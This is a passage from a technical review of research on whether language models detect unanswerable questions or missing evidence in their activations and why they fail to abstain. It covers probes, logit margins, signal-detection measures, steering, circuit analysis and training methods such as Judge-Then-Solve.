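Unlike accuracy and F1, the area under the ROC curve (AUROC) does not depend on the probe's threshold. If the probe's scores for sufficient and insufficient items follow bell curves of equal width, it converts directly to d′:

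d′ = √2 × z(AUROC)

Converting the probe's AUROC to d′ puts it on the same scale as the model's abstentions, which is necessary for measuring the gap between them. An AUROC of 0.76 is a d′ of about 1.0, and 0.90 is about 1.8. The probe's d′ is best treated as a lower limit on the information in the activations, since a probe on another layer or a more complex probe might recover more.

### Probes for unanswerable questions

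In *The Curious Case of Hallucinatory (Un)answerability*, Slobodkin, Goldman and colleagues (2023) trained probes on three models that are now old. The models had to answer questions from three datasets, using passages that did not always contain the answer. In SQuAD 2.0, people wrote the unanswerable questions to look plausible. For Natural Questions (NQ), a set of real Google searches, the researchers paired some questions with a similar paragraph from the same article that did not contain the answer. For MuSiQue, where answering requires combining several paragraphs, they replaced at least one of the paragraphs needed.

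The table gives F1 scores for detecting unanswerable questions with the 11-billion-parameter Flan-T5 model. The "hint" was an instruction about what to do if the question was unanswerable. The last column is the score for calling every question unanswerable, calculated from the share of unanswerable questions in each test set.

| Dataset | Model's answers, no hint | Model's answers, with hint | Probe, last layer, no hint | Probe, first layer, no hint | Calling every question unanswerable |
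|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD 2.0 | 37.3 | 91.5 | 89.9 | 40.1 | 66.7 |
| NQ | 5.7 | 85.6 | 86.1 | 23.0 | 81.6 |
| MuSiQue | 8.2 | 74.7 | 77.5 | 47.4 | 57.4 |

Without the hint, the model rarely abstained, but a probe on its last layer could usually identify the unanswerable questions. Probes did badly on the first layer, which represents each token separately, before the model has related the question to the passage. The signal therefore depends on later computation.

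The hint had almost no effect on the probe but nearly closed the gap between the probe and the model's answers. The large gap without the hint therefore came mostly from a prompt that gave the model no reason to abstain. Some of the improvement probably came from the models abstaining more often in general, since the hint also lowered scores on answerable questions by about 8% on average across the three models. A fair measurement of the internal–output gap requires a prompt that allows abstention.

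F1 is also a poor measure here. On NQ, the probe scores 86.1, only slightly more than it would by calling every question unanswerable. A probe that caught 80% of the unanswerable questions and wrongly flagged 10% of the answerable ones would have about the same F1, despite a respectable d′ of 2.1.

Lavi, Milo and Geva (2025), in *Detecting (Un)answerability in Large Language Models with Linear Directions*, used a simpler method on Llama-3-8B and Gemma-3-12B. They subtracted the average activations over answerable questions from the average over unanswerable ones, which gave a direction in activation space. A new question's score is how far its activations lie along that direction. They computed a candidate direction for each layer and several token positions, then chose the one that most raised the probability of the word "unanswerable" when added to the activations.

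This direction detected 84% of unanswerable questions in Llama and 82% in Gemma on the dataset used to find it, slightly fewer than a trained probe. On other datasets, the trained probe's detection rate fell by 30.2% on average and the direction's by only 7.4%. Unanswerable questions still scored higher than answerable ones on the new datasets, but the best threshold, or criterion in signal detection terms, was different. After Lavi and colleagues reset the threshold for each dataset, the direction did only 2.6% worse on average than one derived from that dataset, so most of its sensitivity carried over. Anyone who reports a probe's accuracy at a fixed threshold on new data could mistake the change in the best threshold for a loss of signal.

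The direction also worked to some extent on questions with no passage. After recalibration, its F1 was 71% to 79% on SelfAware, where questions may be unanswerable because they are subjective or scientifically unsettled. It was only 59% to 62% on CREPE, whose questions contain false assumptions. The signal is not limited to one kind of passage, but it does not cover every reason a question can be unanswerable.

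Lavi and colleagues examined 100 misclassified questions from SQuAD and NQ and found that 26 had the wrong label. Label errors like these lower the measured sensitivity of even a perfect probe.

### What else a probe could detect

A probe learns whatever separates its two sets of training examples, and missing evidence may not be the only difference between them. In the NQ and MuSiQue items, the unanswerable questions come with substituted paragraphs, so a probe could succeed by detecting how well the passage fits the question. A forum post titled *abstention geometry knowledge and behaviour are dissociable* suggests that an "unanswerable" direction might track plausibility instead. The trained probe performs poorly on new datasets, as we would expect if it had partly learned such features.

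Probes for truthfulness have the same problem. Servedio et al. (2025) argue that many studies of these probes used unrealistic synthetic statements, which limits what they show about text that models write themselves. Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Know More Than They Show*, confirmed that activations contain information about whether an answer is true, but found that their probes generalized only between tasks requiring similar skills.

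The information may also be just as available from the text alone, without the activations. In *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026), a probe used the first 48 tokens of a response, before any answer appeared, to predict whether the answer would be right. It reached an AUROC of 0.758 (d′ = 0.99), compared with 0.641 (d′ = 0.51) for a classifier that used only word frequencies. But the probe did not beat a fine-tuned language model that read the same text. The test included only 45 wrong answers, so the estimates are imprecise.

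In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues trained probes to predict whether a model would answer a question correctly, using either the model's own activations or those of other models reading the same question. On standard tests, the model's own activations gave no advantage. The researchers suspect this is because models tend to get the same questions right.

*Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) similarly checks claims that models can report their own internal states. In one earlier experiment, researchers measured how strongly a model's activations favored a fact it had learned over a false one in the prompt, sorted the measurements into three categories, and asked the model to predict the category from examples. Gemma 3 27B was right 48% of the time. Singh and colleagues trained a simple classifier on only the first-layer representations of two names,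 such as France and Rome, and it was right 57% of the time. In another experiment, they randomly reassigned the labels used to define the internal state, so that the meaning of the text no longer helped. The models' accuracy then fell close to what they could get by always giving the most common label.

An outside reader can detect missing evidence in a prompt as well as a probe can, because any competent reader can tell from the text whether a problem lacks a number. Comparing the probe with outside readers matters more when the model lacks knowledge, since the label then depends on what that particular model learned. A simple text classifier is a useful control in both cases. If it matches the probe, the probe may only be detecting wording.

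### Restating the model's confidence

A probe can also pick up information that the output already conveys. In *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers*, Carmichael (2026) trained probes to predict a model's loss on each token, which is higher when the model gave the correct next token a lower probability. In GPT-2, a small model from 2019, the correlation between the probe's score and the loss fell from 0.514 to 0.289 after Carmichael controlled for the overall size of the activations and the probability of the model's top choice. Across 14 models, the same controls removed 60.3% of the correlation on average, with a range of 44% to 76%.

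GPT-2's figure fell further, to 0.211, after controlling for how widely the model spread its probability over possible tokens. The remaining signal was useful in some models. At a setting that flagged 20% of answers, a probe caught about one in eight of the confident errors that a monitor based on output confidence missed. In other models, including Llama 3.1 8B, almost no signal remained.

The 60% figure may not apply to answerability probes, because loss on the next token is not the same as missing evidence. The control is still needed, since a probe with a d′ of 2 is evidence of a gap only if the output has a lower d′ on the same questions. For abstention, the output measure should be the logit margin.

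Even a real internal signal may fail in the cases that matter most. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2026) argues that activations mainly reflect whether a model is recalling knowledge, not whether its answer is true. Some false answers had activations that formed a separate cluster and were easy to detect. Others had activations that largely overlapped with those of true answers, and standard detection methods failed on them. A model that fills in a missing discount from memory might produce activations of the second kind, since it would be recalling something.

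### Estimates of hidden knowledge

The best-known evidence that models contain more information than they express concerns facts rather than missing evidence. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) asked three models about 1,700 questions on spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. For each question, they collected up to 1,000 different answers from the model, added the right one if it was missing, and scored every answer with several methods. They then paired right answers with wrong ones and measured how often each method scored the right answer higher, which is in effect an AUROC within a single question.

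The internal score came from a probe. The external scores were the model's probability of writing the answer, that probability adjusted for length, and its probability of answering "True" when asked whether the answer was correct. To stop the probe from simply learning facts, Gekhman and colleagues made sure that no person, company or work in the training questions or answers appeared in the test.

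The probe's result was on average 40% higher than the best external score's. The gap was 57% for Gemma-2-9B, 48% for Mistral-7B and 14% for Llama-3-8B. In a smaller test of Qwen3-32B, it was 12.5%. One question was which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus. BMW makes an engine that is also called the B58. Gemma gave "BMW" a probability of 0.76 and "Volvo" 0.01. When asked to check answers, it gave "Volvo Buses" and "BMW Group" the same score, 0.98. The probe ranked both right answers above all four wrong ones.

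For about 7% of questions, the probe ranked the right answer above every wrong one even though the model had not produced a right answer in 1,000 attempts and gave the correct one a probability below 1%. The average gap between the probe and the external scores depends on which external scores are used. Asking the model to verify an answer always worked better than using the probability of writing it, and this accounts for Llama's small gap. A trained combination of the external scores might have narrowed the gap further, because only the probe had the benefit of labeled examples.

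In *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says? Mostly Not*, Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) found that the answer depends heavily on which output score the hidden states are compared with. They tested 12 models with 1.2 to 14.8 billion parameters on multiple-choice questions, using a direction calculated from 50 labeled questions. The direction was more accurate than the probability the model assigned to the text of each option in 34 of 36 combinations of model and knowledge benchmark. When the model instead chose among lettered options, the best output score was more accurate than the direction in all 36, by 3.4 to 26.0 percentage points.

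The exception was TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite popular misconceptions. The direction beat the output there in 11 of the 12 models, by up to 41.3 points. A direction based on the answer text without the question was almost as accurate, so most of the first direction's advantage probably came from recognizing true statements in general.

The two studies are compatible. Small models can contain facts that they fail to write down, and much of that knowledge becomes available when the question format suits them. But both studies measure knowledge of an answer, and a model could express that knowledge well and still ignore evidence that no answer exists. To estimate the gap for missing evidence, researchers would need to apply the same approach to questions with and without sufficient evidence, using a prompt that makes abstaining easy.

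### From decoding to use

A probe can decode information that the model never uses, so researchers test whether a signal affects behavior by changing it and checking whether the output changes. They should start from pairs of questions that differ only in whether the evidence is missing, because otherwise the change may alter something else.

Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa (2026), in *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models*, computed separate activation directions in Qwen3-4B for ambiguous questions and for questions that the model lacks the knowledge to answer. For ambiguity, they paired questions such as "When did the 2006 film Casino Royale come out?" with a version that left out the year, so the question could refer to more than one film. For missing knowledge, they replaced a real name with an invented one, as in "Who wrote the novel Starlight Reverie?" For each type, they subtracted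 the average activations of the answerable versions from those of the unanswerable versions, using 64 pairs, and tested the resulting direction on 128 new pairs.

The test was activation steering, which adds a multiple of a direction to the activations while the model runs. Adding either direction in the middle layers made the model abstain more, and subtracting it made the model abstain less. Random directions had no effect. Directions calculated from unrelated sets of questions had consistently smaller effects than those from matched pairs, which suggests that unmatched sets mix in irrelevant differences.

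One test question asked when "the bill" was introduced to the Pledge of Allegiance. Without steering, Qwen3-4B confidently answered 1940. With the ambiguity direction added, the model wrote in its reasoning that there were several pieces of legislation, and it asked which one the user meant.

Steering also increased abstention on questions that the model could answer. When Lavi and colleagues strongly added their direction, the models abstained on 96.8% of unanswerable questions and 95.2% of answerable ones. When they strongly subtracted it, the rates fell to 19.4% and 2.0%. Treating these averages as a single model's rates gives a criterion of −1.8 and a d′ of 0.2 for adding the direction, and a criterion of 1.5 and a d′ of 1.2 for subtracting it. Applying the direction to every question therefore mainly changes the model's willingness to answer.

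A direction can therefore influence abstention without representing missing evidence. In Itai and colleagues' results for ambiguity, steering worked in the middle layers even though ambiguous and clear questions were not well separated there. For missing knowledge, questions with invented names were clearly separated from the other questions in roughly the same layers where steering worked. But the invented names may also have been less familiar as names, so the direction could partly encode unfamiliarity.

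For missing premises, a better set of pairs would delete a number the solution needs from one copy of a problem and a number it doesn't need from another. Only the first copy would be unanswerable, so a direction that separated the two could not simply reflect shorter text or a missing number.

Removing a signal is a more direct test of whether the model relies on it. Slobodkin and colleagues altered the activations of Flan-UL2, another of their models, so that no linear classifier could tell answerable SQuAD questions from unanswerable ones. The F1 score of the model's answers then fell from 50.1 to 31.2. They made this change in the last layer, which feeds directly into the logits, so the drop shows that the output depended on the signal there, but not how earlier layers used it.

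Steering can also push activations further than any real question would. A more realistic test would take the activations for the incomplete version of a question, replace their component along the direction with the one from the complete version, and leave the rest unchanged. If abstentions fell to the rate for complete questions, the model would normally be using the direction. If abstentions did not change, the probe would have found information that is present in the model but does not affect whether it abstains.

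## Where the signal is lost before the answer

A signal that evidence is missing can disappear before it reaches the logit margin, or reach the margin but fall short of the threshold. A misplaced threshold explained most of the failure in a controlled test of logical reasoning, but it explains much less in tests with missing evidence, where the margin separates answerable from unanswerable questions only moderately well. Reasoning models can also write that a fact is missing and then answer anyway, which must be measured differently.

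### Why each step can only lose information

Suppose a model must answer with one of two words. It computes the logit margin, a sum of its last-layer activations multiplied by fixed weights, and gives one answer if the margin is above zero and the other if it is below. Because the margin is calculated from the activations, it can't contain more information about the question than they do. It may contain less, because two questions with different activations can have the same margin, and the margin alone can't distinguish them. The answer depends only on the margin's sign, so it may contain even less.

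Write Y for the label (sufficient or insufficient), h for the last layer's activations, m for the margin and A for the answer. Then

I(Y; h) ≥ I(Y; m) ≥ I(Y; A)

where I is mutual information, the quantity that meta-I measures between confidence and accuracy. This rule is called the data-processing inequality.

The inequality covers all the information at a stage, but a probe finds only some of it. This is how output scores could beat a direction in the hidden states in Armstrong and colleagues' tests. The inequality also applies to earlier stages, so the text of a question contains at least as much information as any layer. Later layers can still be easier for a probe to read because the model has already computed some of what the text implies.

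A reasoning model processes the question again with every token it writes, so its final answer can be better than the one its margin would have given at the start. For such a model, the limit comes from the activations just before the final answer.

### A threshold in the wrong place

*When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (Villuri, Shaik and Doboli, 2026) followed a signal through these stages in Qwen3-0.6B, a small model. In each trial, the model was given some premises and a conclusion, and had to answer YES or NO to whether the conclusion followed. Half of the 1,200 conclusions were valid. The others differed from a valid conclusion by a single edit, such as swapping "application" and "module" in a sentence that made a different claim about each.

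The model answered YES all 1,200 times, so its accuracy was 50% and its answers contained no information about validity. Yet a probe on its 18th layer reached an AUROC of 0.964 on types of logical argument that were not in the probe's training data. The margin between YES and NO had an AUROC of 0.887 without any training, so most of the information had reached the output scores. The average margin was 4.6 standard deviations above the threshold, so even the lowest margins favored YES and the information did not reach the answers.

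To correct this, Villuri and colleagues subtracted one fixed number from every margin. They fitted the number on 29 types of argument, tested it on a 30th, and repeated this for each type. The model's accuracy rose from 50.0% to 81.0%. Using the median margin as the threshold worked just as well and required no labels, only the knowledge that half the conclusions were valid. The probe's accuracy was 89.8%, so moving the threshold recovered 31 of the 40 percentage points between the model's answers and the probe. The other 9 points reflect information that the probe found in the activations but that was missing from the margin.

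Adding four worked examples to the prompt had almost the same effect as the fitted number. The average margin moved to within 0.01 standard deviations of the threshold and accuracy rose to 81.9%, while the margin's AUROC barely changed. When the model could write out its reasoning first, accuracy rose to 90.2%, more than any threshold on the original margin could achieve.

Villuri and colleagues ran the same test on two larger models from the Qwen3 family:

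| Measurement | 0.6B | 4B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe, AUROC | 0.964 | 0.989 | 0.989 |
| Logit margin, AUROC | 0.887 | 0.979 | 0.980 |
| Accuracy, higher of the two logits | 50.0% | 92.3% | 94.3% |
| Accuracy, fitted threshold | 81.0% | 92.7% | 94.2% |
| Accuracy, written response | 50.0% | 93.2% | 84.8% |

In the larger models the threshold was already in about the right place, and the probe was only slightly better than the margin. The 8B model's problem arose after the margin, during writing. It did worse when it wrote its response freely, because 113 of its 1,200 responses contained neither YES nor NO. Choosing whichever of YES and NO had the higher logit worked as well as the fitted threshold, which Villuri and colleagues present as the repair.

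The smallest model may not have fully worked out which conclusions followed, despite the probe's high score. Many invalid conclusions were implausible in themselves, so a probe still reached 0.817 when the researchers removed the premises. The premises mattered most for invalid conclusions that used the same words as valid ones but swapped the words' roles. On those, the probe scored 0.915 with the premises and 0.592 without them.

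### Telling the failures apart

Villuri and colleagues distinguish three regimes, which match the three explanations of a wrong answer set out at the start. They compare the probe with the margin to tell which regime applies.

| Regime | Probe AUROC | Margin AUROC | What should improve the answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miscalibrated | High | High | Moving the threshold or adding worked examples |
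| Concealed | High | Near 0.5 | Only access to the activations |
| Absent | Low | Low | Nothing |

Qwen3-0.6B was mostly miscalibrated on the logic problems. To check that the comparison can also identify absence, the researchers gave the model a spatial task in which it must verify where an ant ends up after a list of moves on a grid. Each wrong position was the right answer to another problem, so the position alone could not show whether it was correct. The model again answered YES every time. With four to six moves, the AUROC was 0.581 for the probe and 0.538 for the margin, which is close to absence. With two or three moves, it was 0.704 and 0.587. The result for these shorter problems doesn't fit any of the regimes neatly, because the model had computed something but less than half of the probe's advantage over chance remained in the margin.

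Even when a probe score is low, written reasoning may help by letting the model compute what it could not compute in one pass.

The regimes also don't cover a margin that favors the wrong answer. When the possible answers were the letters A and B instead of YES and NO, the 4B model's margin had an AUROC of 0.03 in one version of the prompt. Such a margin separates valid from invalid conclusions almost perfectly, but in the wrong direction, so moving the threshold cannot correct the answers.

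These results bear on missing evidence only by analogy, because the task was to judge logical validity. In that task, NO means that the conclusion doesn't follow, which is a direct answer to the prompt and not an abstention. When a word problem is missing a number, the prompt still calls for a numerical answer, so the model has to choose between abstaining and every answer it could give, usually without any reminder that the question might be unanswerable.

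### The margin between answering and abstaining

Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, measured the margin on unanswerable questions directly. They collected 17 tokens that begin an abstention, such as "Unfortunately", "Insufficient" and "Unclear", and treated every other token as the beginning of an answer. The commit–abstain margin is

Δ = (highest logit among answer tokens) − (highest logit among abstention tokens)

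taken just before the model writes its first token. A positive value favors answering. The first token can mislead, since "I" may begin "I don't know" or "I think", but the sign of the margin matched the full response in 97.6% of cases. Most of the exceptions were responses that began with an answer and then reversed course.

The study covered ten models with 3 to 14 billion parameters and three datasets. SQuAD 2.0 and MuSiQue, with one supporting paragraph removed, were used to test for evidence missing from a text. KUQ contains questions that nobody can answer, such as those about future events. The margin's AUROC averaged 0.811 and ranged from 0.640 for Llama 3B on SQuAD 2.0 to 0.913 for Qwen 9B on MuSiQue. The activations must contain at least that much information, by the data-processing inequality. Even so, the margin favored answering on 27% of the unanswerable questions.

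The models wrongly abstained about as often as they wrongly answered, although Nguyen and colleagues describe the problem as a failure to act on a signal. On the half of the data held out for testing, the margin favored answering on 29.6% of unanswerable questions and abstaining on 32.0% of answerable ones, so the models were not reluctant to abstain on average. They made the right choice 69.2% of the time. The margin's average AUROC on these questions was 0.782. If the margins follow two bell curves of equal width, the best threshold would give an accuracy of only about 71%. That is an average gain of about 2 points, compared with 31 for Qwen3-0.6B on the logic problems, although some individual models would gain more.

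### Components that favor answering or abstaining

Nguyen and colleagues also looked for the parts of each model that produce the margin. Each layer contains attention heads, which bring in information from other tokens, and an MLP sublayer, which processes each token separately. Each head and MLP adds its output to a running total, so the margin is approximately the sum of their contributions.

To find the components that matter, the researchers gave each one an adjustable gate that could reduce its output to zero. They trained the gates to raise the margin on answerable questions and lower it on unanswerable ones, once with pressure on every gate to close and once with pressure to open. They call a component commitment-promoting if its gate stayed open despite the pressure to close, and abstention-promoting if its gate stayed closed despite the pressure to open. Together, these components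 form the "commit–abstain circuit", which typically contains about 5% of all components.

The commitment-promoting components tended to come earlier. By 60% to 70% of the way through each model, they outnumbered the abstention-promoting ones by more than two to one, but the numbers were nearly equal by the end. The running total favored answering through most of the layers, even on questions where the model eventually abstained, and turned sharply toward abstaining only in the last 20%. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that models build up a commitment to answer and that the later correction is often too weak to overturn it. However, the order in which contributions are added doesn't affect their total, so the timing describes how a failure unfolds but doesn't explain why the correction is too small.

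The ablation results don't fit the components' names well. Removing the abstention-promoting components made models answer more, as expected, and lowered the margin's AUROC by only 0.03. Removing the commitment-promoting components also made models answer more, although their name implies that models would abstain more. Switches from abstaining to answering outnumbered the reverse by 31.7% to 3.4%, and the AUROC fell by 0.17, compared with 0.07 after removing the same number of random components.

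In signal detection terms, the commitment-promoting components seem to account for much of the model's sensitivity, while the abstention-promoting ones mostly affect its criterion. This is likely because of how the components are selected. Gates stay open for components that push toward answering more strongly on answerable questions than on unanswerable ones, which helps separate the two, and stay closed for components with the opposite pattern. An abstention-promoting component therefore tends to make the two kinds of question harder to separate, which we would not expect from a correct detection of missing evidence that arrives too late.

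Amplifying the components up to threefold also acted like a change of threshold. Strengthening the commitment-promoting components reduced wrongful abstentions from 32.0% to 21.0% of answerable questions but raised unsupported answers from 29.6% to 41.8% of unanswerable ones. Strengthening the abstention-promoting components had the reverse effect, and overall accuracy stayed near 69% in both cases. Amplifying the commitment-promoting components tenfold almost eliminated wrongful abstentions, but amplifying the abstention-promoting ones even a thousandfold did not eliminate unsupported answers. Nguyen and colleagues take this as evidence that the abstention signal is too weak by itself. But at such extremes a component's output outweighs nearly everything else the model has computed, so the result may not apply to normal operation.

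The best evidence that the margin loses information comes from a small neural network that Nguyen and colleagues trained on the separate contributions of the circuit's components. It decided whether to abstain with 81.4% accuracy, 12.2 points higher than using the sign of the margin, and its AUROC was 0.864, compared with 0.782 for the margin. The same kind of network trained on random components reached an AUROC of only 0.757, so training a classifier was not enough to produce the gain. A logistic regression on the circuit's contributions achieved most of the gain. Adding the contributions together evidently discards information that would help tell the questions apart. In Villuri and colleagues' terms, these models fall between miscalibrated and concealed.

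Most of this improvement came from a drop in wrongful abstentions, from 32.0% to 12.7%. Together with the overall accuracy, this implies that unsupported answers fell only from 29.6% to about 25%. A different threshold for the network would divide the gain differently between these two kinds of error.

### A separate route for refusals

A chat model's signal that a question is unanswerable might also go unused because it doesn't activate the mechanism the model learned for refusing harmful requests. Du and Hu (2026), in *Recognition–Refusal Misalignment in LLMs*, tested this idea mainly with questions that break a formal rule, such as a request for the cotangent of −540°, which is undefined. In 11 models, a single direction in the activations separated these questions from answerable ones with an average AUROC of 0.939. The cosine similarity between this direction and the one for refusing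 harmful requests averaged only 0.087, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means no overlap.

Du and Hu conclude that the models represent a question's impossibility but fail to use that information to abstain. The low cosine shows that recognizing an impossible question differs from refusing a harmful one, but abstention may not need the refusal mechanism. The recognition direction was more similar, with a cosine of 0.40, to a direction based on whether models acknowledged the problem in their responses. Adding or subtracting it also changed how often they did so. In Mistral-7B, the effect was 33 to 44 percentage points larger than that of a random direction.

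The evidence is weaker for missing information. Adding the direction on answerable SQuAD questions had an effect only 4 to 24 points larger than adding a random direction. The researchers could not reliably test the reverse because the models almost never abstained on the unanswerable questions to begin with.

### Writing down the gap and answering anyway

*AbstentionOPSD* (Li and Gu, 2026) describes how Qwen3-4B, used as a reasoning model, handled a problem about the total cost of six weeks of physical therapy at $125 per hour. The problem omits the number and length of the sessions. The model wrote that there was not enough information, then that the problem probably expected a number, and answered $750. When it answered, the signal was in the text it had already written as well as in its activations. The final response counts as a failure to abstain, but it mentioned the missing details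 and the assumption of one hour per week, so a careful reader would still learn that the evidence was missing.

Gu and colleagues call this failure the detection-to-abstention gap. They told the second language model, which judged detection, that the question lacked necessary information and asked it whether the response had detected this. Five people labeled 300 responses using the same definition of detection, and the judge model's labels matched theirs 95.7% of the time. The definition is broad because it includes implicit recognition that something is missing.

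Before training, the two models abstained in only about 40% of the cases where they had detected the missing information. Gu and colleagues first tried plain reinforcement learning, which rewarded abstaining on incomplete questions and answering complete ones correctly. They also tried instructing the models to check for missing information before reasoning, without training them.

Their main remedy, Judge-Then-Solve, trains the model to begin its reasoning with a verdict on whether the question is answerable. The model lists what the question provides, checks whether anything necessary is missing, and writes either ANSWERABLE or UNANSWERABLE. If it writes UNANSWERABLE, it must stop reasoning and abstain. Training starts with about 1,100 examples of this format and continues with reinforcement learning, which rewards following the format, acting consistently with the verdict, and abstaining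 or answering correctly. It also slightly penalizes long responses that fail to abstain when they should.

| Model | Method | Detected | Abstained | Abstained when detected | Complete questions answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | None | 45.3% | 18.6% | 41.1% | 100.0% |
| | Plain reinforcement learning | 64.7% | 52.7% | 81.4% | 99.4% |
| | Instruction only | 56.5% | 52.7% | 93.3% | 99.6% |
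| | Judge-Then-Solve | 88.7% | 88.5% | 99.8% | 92.4% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking | None | 52.9% | 21.1% | 40.0% | 100.0% |
| | Plain reinforcement learning | 69.4% | 63.6% | 91.7% | 99.0% |
| | Instruction only | 72.8% | 65.8% | 90.4% | 98.8% |
| | Judge-Then-Solve | 72.9% | 72.4% | 99.3% | 94.7% |

The paper's tables give Qwen3 a detection rate of 69.4% after plain reinforcement learning, but its text gives 77.8%. Given the model's abstention rate of 63.6%, it acted on 92% of its detections if the tables are correct, or 82% if the text is.

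Judge-Then-Solve brings the share of detections that lead to abstention close to 100%, but the format almost guarantees this because the model must stop as soon as it writes UNANSWERABLE. In most of the remaining failures, the model doesn't detect that the question is incomplete. Qwen3 still missed 27% of the incomplete questions, about as many as with the instruction alone. The DeepSeek model's detection rate nearly doubled, from 45.3% to 88.7%. The early, explicit check may have helped it detect more gaps, or the training may have lowered its threshold for declaring questions unanswerable.

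Accuracy on complete questions fell more than the reported rates suggest. Gu and colleagues report that the correct rate fell from 91.8% to 86.8% for the DeepSeek model and from 97.5% to 93.4% for Qwen3, but these rates exclude questions on which the model abstained. If abstentions count as failures, the share of complete questions answered correctly fell to about 80% for DeepSeek and 88% for Qwen3.

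The training also discourages some useful responses. When a question was incomplete, the judge that assigned the rewards treated a formula with the unknown left in as an unsupported answer. Tong and colleagues reward such a formula more than a plain abstention. A model trained by one method would therefore look worse by the other's standard, even if models trained by the two methods detected missing premises equally well.

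### Training on a single question

Li and Gu, who also worked on Judge-Then-Solve, obtained a similar improvement from one unlabeled question. It asks for the cost of a 36-minute payphone call whose price drops to $0.20 per minute after 16 minutes, but omits the initial price.

Their method, AbstentionOPSD, uses two copies of the same model. One copy is given only the question and writes a response. The other is also given a two-sentence instruction to answer if the question is answerable and to abstain if not. At each token of the response, training moves the first copy's probabilities toward those of the second, so the first copy learns to behave as if it had the instruction. Li and Gu made ten training updates, each based on 32 responses to the payphone question.

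Li and Gu then tested Qwen3-4B on 744 other questions in mathematics, history and science. Abstention on unanswerable questions rose from 47.0% to 86.1%, while correct answers to answerable ones fell from 90.6% to 87.1%. When they restored the initial price and trained on that version instead, abstention did not improve, so the effect depended on the missing price.

Much of the gain didn't require training. Giving the original model the two-sentence instruction raised abstention to 74.8%. As with the hint that Slobodkin and colleagues used, this suggests that part of the gap arose because the original prompt never mentioned abstaining. But permission to abstain doesn't always close the gap. Liu and colleagues told their five models to avoid extra assumptions and to reply "I don't know" if information was missing, yet most still abstained on fewer than half of the unanswerable problems.

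To measure written detection, Li and Gu gave a judge model the question and the reasoning but not the final answer. The reasoning counted only if it identified a specific problem, such as a missing premise; hesitation alone was not enough. Before training, Qwen3-4B identified a problem in 316 of 404 unanswerable questions but still gave an unsupported answer to 135 of those (42.7%). After training, it identified a problem in 356 and gave an unsupported answer to 16 (4.5%). Total failures to abstain fell by about 158, and 119 of these came from fewer unsupported answers after a written detection. Most of the improvement therefore came from the model acting on the problems it wrote down, though it also wrote down more of them.

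### Written and hidden detection

Li and Gu also measured detection with probes, which they trained on the original model's activations to separate answerable from unanswerable questions. They did not retrain the probes after the ten updates, yet the average AUROC across layers fell only from 0.957 to 0.955. Li and Gu conclude that the model could already detect missing premises and that training changed only how it responded to them.

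However, those activations came from the end of the reasoning, when the model had usually already written that something was missing. The probes may have picked up that statement instead of an earlier, unspoken detection. Liu and colleagues' finding that their probes became more accurate as the reasoning progressed is ambiguous for the same reason. The reasoning may have helped the models determine that the problem was unanswerable, or it may only have given the probes more text about missing information to draw on. Comparing the probes with a text classifier that is given only the written reasoning would help decide between these explanations.

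Written detection is related to hidden detection, but it also depends on how readily a model expresses doubt and how strictly a judge defines detection. In Li and Gu's study, written detection rose from 78% to 88% of unanswerable questions while the probes' AUROC stayed the same. The model may have become more likely to write down what it had already detected. The comparison is imperfect because the two measurements used different questions, and Li and Gu did not count how often the model reported missing premises in answerable questions.

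The wording of the prompt can also make models seem more aware than they are. Liu and colleagues interrupted models that were going to fail and asked them to explain why the question was unanswerable. The models often correctly explained what was wrong with the problem, but the request had already revealed that it was unanswerable. A fairer test would ask whether the question was answerable and include complete problems.

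Hidden signals can be useful even if they partly reflect the text. Liu and colleagues built a system that monitors a model's activations during reasoning and steers it toward abstaining when they indicate an unanswerable problem. In DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, abstention on unanswerable problems rose from 16.9% to 60.9%, while accuracy on answerable ones fell by one point. The activations therefore contained information that the model had not acted on, whether or not the model had written it down.

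Researchers could separate the two kinds of detection by applying a probe at the end of the question, before the model writes anything, and then scoring the model's reasoning on the same answerable and unanswerable questions for mentions of missing information. If the early probe score predicts which unanswerable questions the model will abstain on, even when its reasoning doesn't mention missing information, then hidden detection contributes to abstention separately from the written reasoning. If the score predicts abstention only through what the model writes, the written reasoning is the stage to study.

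## How models set the threshold for abstaining

A model abstains when the doubt a question raises exceeds the model's threshold for answering. Models with similar sensitivity can have very different thresholds, and a single line in the prompt can change a model's abstention rate by tens of percentage points.

### Comparing confidence with a threshold

Research on people and animals often divides the decision to answer or abstain into two stages. The observer first forms some confidence in its best answer, then gives that answer only if its confidence exceeds a threshold. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, tested whether this account fits GPT-4o, DeepSeek 671B, Qwen 80B and Gemma 3 27B.

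In the first phase, the models answered 1,000 multiple-choice questions about obscure facts, such as who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010. Each question had four options, and the models could not abstain. The measure of confidence was the probability a model gave to its chosen option, rescaled to roughly match the model's accuracy. GPT-4o got 63.7% of the questions right.

The second phase repeated the questions with a fifth option for abstaining. GPT-4o chose it 56.6% of the time and was right on 69.1% of the questions it still answered. Kumaran and colleagues modeled the probability of abstaining as a function of the confidence from the first phase:

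P(abstain) = 1 / [1 + e^((C − T)/s)]

Here C is confidence, T is the confidence at which the model abstains half the time, and s sets how gradually abstention falls as confidence rises. GPT-4o's estimated T is about 77%, and its estimated s is about 20 percentage points. With these values, it would abstain on 73% of questions where its confidence was 57%, and on 27% where it was 97%. A high T makes a model abstain readily, so it corresponds to a low criterion c.

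The 77% threshold is uncertain, because the supplement's coefficients for a statistical model that uses only confidence give a threshold of 56%. The main text's figure comes from a model that also includes question difficulty, but difficulty barely improved the fit, so it is unlikely to explain the difference. The threshold also depends partly on the prompt, which warned that some questions might have no correct option and added, "It's better to be safe than sorry."

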